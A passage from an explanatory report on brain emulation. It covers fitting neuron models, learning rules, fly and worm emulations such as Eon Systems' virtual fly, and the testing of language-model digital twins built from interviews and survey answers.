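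The most detailed models simulate every atom of an ion channel. These simulations usually cover nanoseconds, and at best a few microseconds, but many channels take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to help supply values for simpler models, not to emulate a brain themselves.

### Filling in the missing values

The direct way to find a neuron's parameters is to record from it, run a model of it, and adjust the model until its output matches the recording. Modellers used to do this by hand. Later programs tried many sets of values, kept the best and varied them again. Newer simulators calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, which is the difference between the model's output and the recording. They then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it, much as engineers train AI systems.

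Modellers who lack recordings can also fit a network to a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the wiring among 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, then trained the network to detect motion by adjusting the properties of its neurons and synapses. The activity of its neurons agreed with measurements from 26 studies, although the researchers had not trained it on recordings. This is good evidence that wiring and function together can narrow down properties that neither gives alone.

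The fit is less complete than this suggests. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that the published results are averages over groups of 50 trained copies, and that no single copy gives the correct preferred direction to every subtype of two important types of motion-sensing cell. An emulation has to run as one model, so a good average across copies would not be enough.

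A model's success at a task is weak evidence that its fitted values are right. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance could work quite differently inside. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection weights more different. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with a fly's wiring and one trainable number per connection, which learned tasks that included adding numbers such as 38 and 45. Its success at addition is no reason to think that the trained weights match those of a real fly.

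Recordings have a similar problem. In the integrate-and-fire equation, doubling both the effect of every synapse, from 0.275 to 0.55 mV, and the distance from rest to threshold, from 7 to 14 mV, leaves the neuron firing at exactly the same moments. No recording of spikes could distinguish the two versions, although either would predict the spikes equally well.

Different settings that produce the same behavior under one condition are a problem if they produce different behavior under another. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* explains that different combinations of ion channels can produce similar spiking. Two neurons with different combinations could look the same in a recording but respond differently to a drug that blocks one of the channels. Passive recording can also mislead about connections. If neuron A usually fires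 just before neuron B, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both.

Experimenters can settle many such cases by intervening, for example switching A on with light and seeing whether B responds. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want systematic experiments of this kind across whole small nervous systems. They also cite an analysis suggesting that a highly predictive model of the worm built from recordings alone would need almost ten times as much data as exists.

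In a human brain, modellers will have to infer most values from structure instead. In 2021, Holler and colleagues showed that this can work for the strength of synapses. They measured it in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Similar studies could link receptors and cell shape to other properties, but would have to show that the relationships hold across brain regions and species, because Holler and colleagues studied only one part of the mouse cortex.

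### Learning rules

The largest uncertainty is how a brain's connections change. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a few hundred milliseconds after use, and simple equations describe these brief changes fairly well. Changes that last hours or days depend on chains of chemical reactions and newly made proteins. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow and remove synapses. Researchers understand these slower processes much less well.

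A common rule for lasting changes in synapses uses the timing of spikes. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. This basic rule fails to reproduce the effects of bursts and different firing rates, so modellers have added terms for groups of spikes or for calcium entering the cell. They base these rules on particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, and it is unclear whether the rules also hold for normal brain activity.

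The fly again offers a simple case. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to one class of synapse in Shiu's model, from the Kenyon cells to the neurons that make a fly approach or avoid a smell. When punishment accompanies an odour, each synapse onto an approach neuron weakens by

η × e × d × w₀

where *e* is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, *d* is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment, *w₀* is the synapse's original weight, and *η* is a learning rate of 0.000005. If *e* is 50 spikes a second and *d* is 100, one pairing removes 2.5% of the original weight.

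After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to it fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their response to an unpunished odour fell only slightly. The model could then learn to avoid a second odour without forgetting the first. But Asis chose the learning rate, reversed the sign of 44 neurons' outputs, multiplied the strength of one class of connections by eight, and delivered the punishment by making the dopamine neurons fire. The synapses kept 74% of their weakening over a later rest period because Asis had set them to recover by 1% per trial, and 0.99³⁰ is 0.74. The experiment shows that a connectome can support this kind of learning, but it doesn't show how long a fly would remember.

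A reasonable learning rule can also fail if the rest of the model is slightly inaccurate. Minnick and colleagues added a similar rule to their unadjusted network, in which most Kenyon cells kept firing after the odour had gone. Punishment without an odour weakened the synapses almost as much as punishment with one. The network learned to associate punishment with an odour only after the researchers corrected the overactive neurons.

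### Why a scan cannot reveal the rules

To derive a learning rule, researchers would like to measure a synapse, expose it to a known pattern of activity, and measure it again. Electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they allow only one measurement. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but no two mice start with the same synapses, so the comparison shows average differences rather than how any one connection changed. Microscopes for living tissue can image the same place repeatedly but cannot follow all the fine wiring and molecules involved. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they lack the normal inputs and chemistry of a brain.

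Without learning rules, the result would be a frozen-weights emulation. If the scan and the rest of the model were accurate enough, it might recognise a face, recall an old memory or answer a question. It might also keep track of a short conversation through ongoing activity and brief changes at its synapses. But it would not remember the conversation the next day, learn a new name or improve at a task. Such a model could be useful for studying reflexes or perception, but not for continuing a person's life.

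Slightly wrong learning rules might be worse than none, because each mistaken change would affect later activity and cause further changes. After weeks, the emulation could have a different personality or stop functioning sensibly. A short test might not reveal an error in the rules. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories but leave people able to talk and recognise their friends, which suggests that small chemical differences can alter learning without immediately disrupting other abilities.

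### What measuring the rules would cost

Researchers could grow neurons of a known type from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen way under chosen chemical conditions, fix them after a set time, and measure the molecules in each cell. Because fixing kills the cells, each sample shows only one point in time, and tracking a change takes many samples.

The cost depends mainly on how many measurements the rules require, which nobody knows. If each costs $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time, a million measurements would cost about $100 million with equipment included, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The smaller programme would cost much less than scanning a human brain, but the larger one could cost more than the microscopes for the cheapest proposed scan.

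A thousand cell types, ten patterns of stimulation, ten chemical conditions and ten end points make a million combinations. Measuring each combination a hundred times, to average out differences between cells, would take a hundred million measurements. Far fewer measurements would be enough if the same learning rule applied to many cell types, but even a hundred million might not be enough if neurons learned differently in a dish from how they learn in a brain. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and more money would not remove that wait.

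Most of this would probably need to be done only once, since people differ more in their wiring than in the rules for how it changes. But the rules must also vary somewhat from person to person, because inherited differences in proteins affect learning. An upload might therefore need the person's genome as well as their connectome.

### Whether coarse models could be enough

The best evidence that coarse models can work is Shiu's model. It leaves out the shape of every neuron and treats all neurons alike, yet it still predicts which cells control feeding, even when its one fitted number is off by 30%. Brains also keep working despite noise and damage, and some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. This robustness would be hard to explain if brains depended on the exact state of every molecule.

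But feeding and grooming in a fly are favourable cases because both use short pathways from sensory neurons to the cells that trigger a movement, and most of the predictions were only about whether a cell would respond. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines function, while learning has a greater role in the mammalian cortex. A human emulation would have to reproduce much of what the person had learned, and run for far longer than the one-second simulations in which Shiu and colleagues tested their model.

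The case for including molecular detail in a model is strongest for learning, mood and other slow changes. Drugs that act on particular receptors can change all of these while leaving the wiring in place. In the worm, measured signals don't spread as the anatomy predicts, partly because some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. A coarse model that leaves out such effects can be accurate for a second and still go wrong over a day.

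Even if molecules matter, an emulation may not have to simulate them. A modeller could count a synapse's receptors in the scan, use the count to set one number for the synapse's strength, and then ignore the receptors. Learning might be simplified in a similar way, with a few slowly changing quantities replacing thousands of chemical reactions. This approach would require a more informative scan, but the running model could stay fairly simple. It seems more promising than relying on synapse counts alone or simulating every reaction, though nobody has shown that it works for a whole brain.

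Researchers can test these possibilities by adding one kind of detail at a time to models of small animals and checking whether the models' predictions improve. Deng proposes starting with the worm, combining its wiring with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

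## Testing an emulation on worms and flies

A model can move like a fly even if its internal workings are different, so researchers would have to compare it with living animals in several ways. They would fit the model to part of a recording of an animal's neurons and see whether it predicts the rest. They would switch the same neurons on or off in the animal and the model and compare the effects. They would also give the model a body and compare its movements with the animal's, including in situations not used to fit the model. Finally, they would check whether experience changes the model in the same way as it changes the animal.

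A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. A program that has learned which neurons tend to fire together may predict ordinary activity well, but it will probably fail when an experimenter silences some of those neurons, because it does not contain the connections that cause the activity. Another model might respond correctly for a second but be unable to learn.

Success at a task is a particularly poor guide to an emulation's accuracy. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that an emulation should score well for matching the animal's internal activity, not for reaching the food sooner. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain acts as a compass. A bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and it persists in darkness. An emulated fly should have the same bump, whether or not it is walking.

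The recordings needed for such comparisons are still incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best cover about half the worm's neurons and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. They last minutes to hours and often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

### The 2025 grading scales

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on two sets of scales, one for what a model does and one for what is inside it. The first set covers how complex the model's behaviour is, how much of a personality it has, whether it copes with situations unlike those in its data, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

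They also define a "minimal brain emulation", a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation rather than just a simulation. The table applies the internal scales and the requirements on Zanichelli and colleagues' website to Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain.

| Feature | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Minimal emulation | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome | Yes |
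| Neurons covered | Small circuit | Whole body | Nearly all in the brain | 91.5% |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neurons | Some diversity | Excitatory or inhibitory only |
| Neuron model | Not graded | Several compartments | At least a point neuron | Point neuron |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds | Fast enough for spikes | Fast enough for spikes |
| Plasticity | None | Includes growth and pruning | Not listed | None |
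| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed | None |

The requirements don't include plasticity, so a model with fixed weights might still qualify. For anyone interested in uploading, that makes them lenient. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a model that meets the requirements is only a candidate, and that its accuracy is a separate question.

Shiu's model has 127,400 neurons, which is 91.5% of those in the finished map and just short of the current threshold of 95%. Its lack of cell types is a more serious shortcoming. Adding the missing neurons requires only a more complete map, but giving thousands of cell types their own properties requires measurements that mostly don't exist.

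Zanichelli and colleagues also scored 12 landmark simulations from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes the simulations as strong on connectivity and limited on behavioural validation. Modellers have mostly copied the wiring seen under a microscope and have done much less to check how the simulations behave.

### The worm

*C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case, because it has so few neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram for so long. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. It has produced one program for the nervous system and another for the muscles, skin and surrounding fluid. The simulated body swims and crawls convincingly, but in the early demonstrations a preset wave of muscle contractions drove it, rather than the simulated nervous system. Those demonstrations therefore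 tested only the mechanics of the body.

BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, goes further by simulating the feedback between a worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. Its simulated neurons sense a chemical given off by food, their activity drives the muscles of a three-dimensional body, and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense next. The model worm approaches the food in zigzags, as real worms do. Each simulated neuron has several compartments, which makes it far more detailed than those in the fly model.

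But the model contains only 136 neurons, 45% of the total, so it doesn't meet the requirement to cover nearly the whole brain. Its developers also fitted the connection strengths so that the neurons' activity would rise and fall together roughly as it does in recordings of real worms, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the model is accurate. They then removed connections from the model and watched its movement change. This would count as a test of the emulation only if removing the same connections in living worms changed their movement in the same way.

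The worm's wiring diagram has not been enough to emulate it, partly because most of its neurons respond with smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, and a modeller has to find out how each one does so. More wiring diagrams would not help much, since researchers already have about ten, from worms of both sexes and several ages. Modellers need measurements of how the neurons respond and affect one another, and even the best recordings miss half of the neurons.

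### Eon Systems' fly

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, cleaning itself and eating a slice of banana. Next to the fly, a cloud of lights represented its brain. The next day its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The claim spread widely, and two days later the company explained how the system worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

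The company had joined together several published models. The brain was Shiu's integrate-and-fire model, and Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer, according to Троицкий вариант. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real one. The two models exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activated taste neurons, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
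2. The activity spread through the connectome for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software read the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 controlled turning, oDN1 controlled forward speed, another group triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those signals into movement, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The connectome therefore affected when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but the controllers coordinated its movements. In a living fly, around 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated movements of six legs, and Eon simulated none of these neurons. A fly also has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affected the body.

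The company openly acknowledges most of this. It calls the visual activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. But according to Carboncopies, the lights in the video came from the visual model, not the model that steered the fly. The visual model is the task-trained network of Lappalainen and colleagues. It uses a circuit template averaged over many repeats of the same circuit, so it doesn't describe one fly's vision.

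Two accuracy figures circulated with the video. Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" matches the share of Shiu's tested predictions that agreed with experiments. Shiu's study had no simulated body, so the figure cannot measure how well the virtual fly behaves. The announcement, excerpted on Human Progress, also said that the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Троицкий вариант could not find that number in the study. It may come from the screen of 106 cell types, in which most of the correct predictions were that there would be no effect.

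The neuroscientists quoted in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) objected mainly to the lack of evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report with enough code and detail for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the behaviour compared with real data on clearly defined measures, and noted that the simulated fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. Nayebi is right about the strengths, but the model makes some use of predicted neurotransmitters.

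Andregg stood by the claim and told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the Preserving Hope newsletter, replies that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was any other model containing some real anatomy. The essay also argues that the fly in the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk), because the body model can already do all three.

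By the tests at the start of this section, Eon's fly falls short of its publicity, but it is more than an animation. Its brain model passed some real tests of disturbance before Eon gave it a body. The demonstration adds no comparison with held-out recordings, no measured comparison with a fly's movements, and no learning. By mid-October 2026 the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on it. The closed loop is still useful engineering, because researchers can't test a brain model's behaviour without a body and a world.

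### The male fly map and its demonstrations

Eon's fly had no nerve cord because the 2024 map covered only the brain. The male fly map, which appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, covers both the brain and the nerve cord, so a modeller can trace a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of the legs within one connectome.

Scientists mainly want the map for other reasons. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it allows the first comparison of both sexes in an animal with complex social behaviour. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* lists 289 neurons found only in males, 71 found only in females, and 138 found in both sexes but with different shapes and wiring. These must be types of neuron, not single cells, and the count is higher than in some other reports. These types are most common in areas that integrate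 information and make decisions, and rarer in basic sensory and motor circuits.

An accompanying study traced the pathways from taste receptors on the legs, wings, mouthparts and throat to the circuits for swallowing and walking. The researchers treat the result as a source of hypotheses about which neurons to manipulate in living flies. Comparing the sexes suggests a demanding test for emulation. Models built by the same rules from the male and female maps should differ in courtship and fighting as real males and females do.

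Within days, programmers had connected the map to Doom, Minecraft, a robot and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the source code where it was available and concluded that most of these demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connections until the network did the task. A program that is flexible enough can learn to play from almost any rich source of signals, so its success is weak evidence about flies.

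A hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), explains in detail why the loop is hard to close. Its builder ran all 166,700 neurons with Shiu's equations, supplied visual input from a webcam, and used the motor neurons' output to drive a small walking machine. When images entered through the light-sensing cells, the signal died out within a few layers. Cells in a real fly's early visual system mostly signal through graded voltages, and they fall silent in a model that transmits only spikes. The neurons that carry visual information towards the central brain kept firing at 0.9 spikes a second regardless of the image. According to the builder, two other projects added a constant current or background noise to get around this, but still reported weak or absent responses further along the pathway.

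The builder solved this by computing motion with ordinary software and injecting the result directly into the neurons that detect movement. The wiring then responded sensibly. One direction of motion made the left-hand DNa02 steering neuron fire at 26 spikes a second and the right-hand one at 2. An approaching object made the giant fibre, the escape neuron, fire 132 times a second. Motion sensors on the walking machine sent signals back to the model's sense of balance, which closed the loop, although software replaced the first stages of vision.

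Any stimulus above about 7 millivolts also set off some 410 neurons in the smell and memory areas, which then fired 400 times a second and never stopped. This resembles the overactive Kenyon cells that Minnick and colleagues found in a similar model. A real fly must have something that stops this firing, which the equations leave out.

### Replacing or shuffling the wiring

If an emulation's behaviour comes from the connectome, scrambling the connectome should make the behaviour worse. A tester can swap connections at random, replace the brain with a different network, or feed the body noise. If the simulated fly still walks just as well, the wiring did not produce the walking.

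About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the point with what it called a digital sphinx. The group used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. According to Троицкий вариант, the worm network received the fly's sensory signals, and a small additional network, trained on the gait of real flies, connected the worm network's outputs to the legs. The sphinx walked with realistic joint movements and coordinated all six legs. This makes no biological sense, because a fly has 384 motor neurons for its legs alone, by the count in *Fly Rig Anatomy*, which is more than all the neurons in the worm.

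The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence for or against Eon's connectome having contributed to the behavior. The connectome may still have contributed, since Eon assigned the output neurons roles that experiments in flies support. Eon's post describes no run with shuffled wiring or random signals. Such a run would be easy to do and would show how much of the sequence of walking, grooming and feeding depends on the brain model.

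Shuffling can also mislead. Modellers usually adjust the settings that a connectome does not supply until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled network the same settings, which puts it at a disadvantage. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured how much this matters in three models of fly circuits. One procedure gave both networks settings that worked for the real wiring, and another gave each network its own best settings. A stricter version allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies.

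With its real wiring, the compass circuit maintained a bump of activity in 42% of 400 combinations of settings. Networks in which every neuron kept its number of connections but got new partners never did, even when each network was given its own best settings. This is strong evidence that the wiring makes the compass work. In a model of smell learning, keeping reward signals separate from punishment signals also helped under every procedure.

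Another result from the learning model reversed when Liu allowed only settings consistent with experimental data. Without that limit, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons were 9 percentage points more accurate than shuffled ones, even when each network had its own best settings. With it, they were 9 points less accurate. The result depended on one quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a particular subtype. Imaging of living flies implies a share of about 44%. Around that value, the model with real wiring learned adequately in 1 of 120 settings, while one of the shuffled versions did so in 34%. Since flies do learn smells, Liu concludes that the model is inadequate, not that the fly's wiring is bad.

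In Liu's third case, the usual comparison unfairly ranked a nearly equivalent network below a damaged one. Rotating the wiring of the fly's visual system by 180 degrees should leave a network that works almost as well, provided that whatever reads its output is rotated too. But with settings trained on the original wiring, the rotation increased the network's error by 32%, while a shuffle that destroyed the visual filters increased it by only 7%.

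This weakens the control experiment as evidence for Shiu's model. In that experiment, MN9 almost never fired when the weights were shuffled, but Shiu and colleagues had chosen the strength per synapse to suit the real wiring. A fairer test would be to refit that strength for each shuffled network, then check whether sugar activates the feeding neurons without activating everything else. The predictions that succeeded in living flies don't depend on the shuffle and remain the better evidence.

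How the connectome is shuffled also matters. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that had to find food, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with randomised versions of it. After nearly 600 generations, the animals with randomised brains were doing better. Taken at face value, this would mean the fly's wiring is worse than random wiring.

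Park found a different explanation. In the fly, only 0.012% of the output from smell receptors goes straight to the neurons that command movement. Two standard ways of shuffling the wiring raised that to more than 10%, which gave the randomised animals a shortcut from smell to movement that was useful in a simple world. When Park shuffled only the interior and left the connections at both ends alone, the average difference between real and shuffled wiring nearly vanished. Rewiring the real connectome to include the shortcut improved its score in all ten repeats, while a similar number of swaps that created no shortcuts did not. Even a comparison that looks fair can therefore depend on a single feature changed by the shuffle, so a tester needs to compare the routes from sense to muscle in both networks before attributing a difference in score to the rest of the brain.

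## Building a model of a person from interviews, writings and video

A model built from what a person has said, written or done has no wiring to compare with the person's brain, so its builders can only check whether it answers and acts as the person would. Nearly all such models are language models supplied with a file about one person. The builders choose a record of the person and a way to get it into the model, then test the model on answers it has not seen. Collecting and loading the record have become cheap. Testing is difficult because two common scoring methods can give opposite results for the same model.

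### Choosing the record

The most thorough comparison of different records is a Stanford-led study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Its latest version, from November 2026, uses a much newer language model than the first. The researchers collected demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers and a two-hour spoken interview from each of 1,052 American adults.

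An AI program conducted the interviews, reading out 99 questions from an existing script about people's life stories, families, work and views on society. After each answer, a language model either generated a follow-up question or moved on. There were about 82 follow-ups per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average and received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys.

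Survey histories are easier to collect and share. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) publishes the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, which took each person about 2.4 hours. Many organisations already hold similar records. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years and was not designed for making twins.

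For someone who has died, private messages and social media posts may be the only material left. Start-ups make simulations of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. But people write about only some parts of their lives. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no text at all, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so a current one might do better.

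A record's relevance seems to matter more than its length. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on a later survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The full interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, somebody who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

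### Choosing the method

The simplest method is to put the whole record into the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering, along with an instruction to reply as this person would. If the record is too long, the builder can use retrieval, in which software searches the record for passages related to each question and adds only those to the prompt. The model never sees what the search misses. The search can miss evidence of traits that affect every answer, such as shyness, because few questions mention them.

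Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on one person's writing or on many people's answers. A team led by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions as the philosopher Daniel Dennett would. Experts told Dennett's real answers from the model's more often than they would have by chance, but ordinary readers did not.

Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen variations on their survey data, and the choice made little difference. The table shows accuracy on 88 questions they kept out of the record. An answer scores 100% if it matches the person's and less the further away it is.

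| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All survey answers in the prompt | 71.7% |
| The same, with instructions to reason first | 70.4% |
| A summary of the answers in the prompt | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 500 of the participants | 69.6% |
| Random guessing | 59.2% |
| The person's own answers, repeated later | 81.7% |

The evidence on summaries is mixed, as *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out. Toubia and colleagues lost nearly four percentage points by summarising, but Park and colleagues lost less than one when they reduced the interviews to bullet points. That small loss suggests that the model relied more on the facts in the interviews than on the speaker's way of talking. For all three models Kinzinger and Hartmann tried with the German data, the original questions and answers worked better than a written portrait of the person.

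A short, well-chosen record can work better than a long one. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes a program that finds which survey answers help predict whether a person will buy a product at a given price. Using data from 20 people and 20 products, the program selected seven questions about two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands. It also produced a written rule for when each trait should affect the prediction.

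Deng and colleagues then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products. The participants had answered the purchase questions twice. Measured against their first answers, accuracy rose from 57.3% with the full transcript to 62.3%. Against their second answers, it rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. The improved twin is still a poor predictor, since a coin toss would be right half the time and the participants gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases. The gain suggests that irrelevant material was reducing accuracy, at least for the small model they used. A twin meant to answer any question would need a selection like this for every subject.

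### Testing on answers the model has not seen

A test can't measure how well a twin predicts a person's answers if those answers are already in its record. Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. When a twin's record included survey answers, they removed the question it had to predict. They also compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and dropped the 27 survey questions that overlapped, which left 150.

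People do not answer perfectly consistently either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. A model can hardly be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves, so researchers often report normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's accuracy on the retest

The table applies this to the latest results.

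| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Kinzinger and Hartmann quote lower figures from an earlier version of the study: 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews and surveys together, and 0.74 for demographics. The newer language model probably explains most of the rise.

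The earlier version also had a normalised accuracy of only 0.66 for economic games, in which participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger with it. The newer model still has this problem, and two-hour interviews about participants' lives did not improve its predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. Using participants' own retest choices as the prediction gave an error of 0.21.

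*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the survey result as the strongest evidence available for models of particular people, but also as narrow, because it concerns recorded answers to questionnaires. It does not show whether a twin could fool the person's friends in conversation or stay accurate over the years. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data but before they made the revisions.

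### How an average guess can look personal

Normalised accuracy is easy to misread, because a prediction that uses no personal information can score well on it. Suppose four people rate their trust in their neighbours from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. Two weeks later, each person's rating has moved by one point. The table compares the retest with two sets of predictions. Accuracy is 1 minus one-tenth of the average error.

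| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation with first ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| Own retest | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Predict 6 for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.94 | none |
| Right order, two points too high | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Predicting 6 for everyone doesn't distinguish Ann from Dev, but it achieves a normalised accuracy of 0.94, which sounds like a nearly perfect copy of each person. The predictions in the last row put all four people in the right order with the right gaps between them, yet they score lower because they are all two points too high.

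The same thing happens with real data. Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins reached 87.67% of retest accuracy. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed the test and added a simple baseline, which predicted that each person would give the average of the other participants' answers. In this reconstruction, the baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0%. Random guessing reaches 72%, calculated from the figures in Toubia and colleagues' comparison.

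A fairer score would start from the best guess that ignores the individual:

(model's accuracy − impersonal guess) ÷ (retest accuracy − impersonal guess)

By this measure, the latest survey results from Park and colleagues still look good. Models built from demographics close only 5% of the gap between the most common answer and the retest, but those built from interviews close 50%, and those built from both interviews and surveys close 67%. The Twin-2K-500 twins get a negative score because they did worse than the average answer.

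The choice of questions may explain much of this difference. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, which people also discuss in interviews. Most of the held-out tasks in Twin-2K-500 are judgement puzzles or buying decisions, and a personality test gives few clues to either. The two studies also used different language models and scored answers differently, so the comparison is only rough.

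### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to a person's answer. Correlation across people on a single question measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher than whom. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring by algorithm to willingness to share misinformation, and gave the same questions to the participants' digital twins.

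| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy. It did raise the correlation, but the result was still low, at about 0.20. The twins' answers therefore accounted for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people on a typical question.

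For one outcome, how little control people felt they had, adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking people, but their answers were hardly any closer to the right numbers.

Correlation can also mislead if it is calculated across questions within one person instead of across people on one question, a distinction made in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). The within-person correlation can be high even for a model that knows nothing about the individual, because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than anxious. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations within each person. This probably explains why a model given only demographics achieved a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality scores, even though its error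 was no smaller than if it had predicted the sample average for everyone.

Ahn and colleagues went further and measured how much there was to predict. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from it

deviation = stable part + noise

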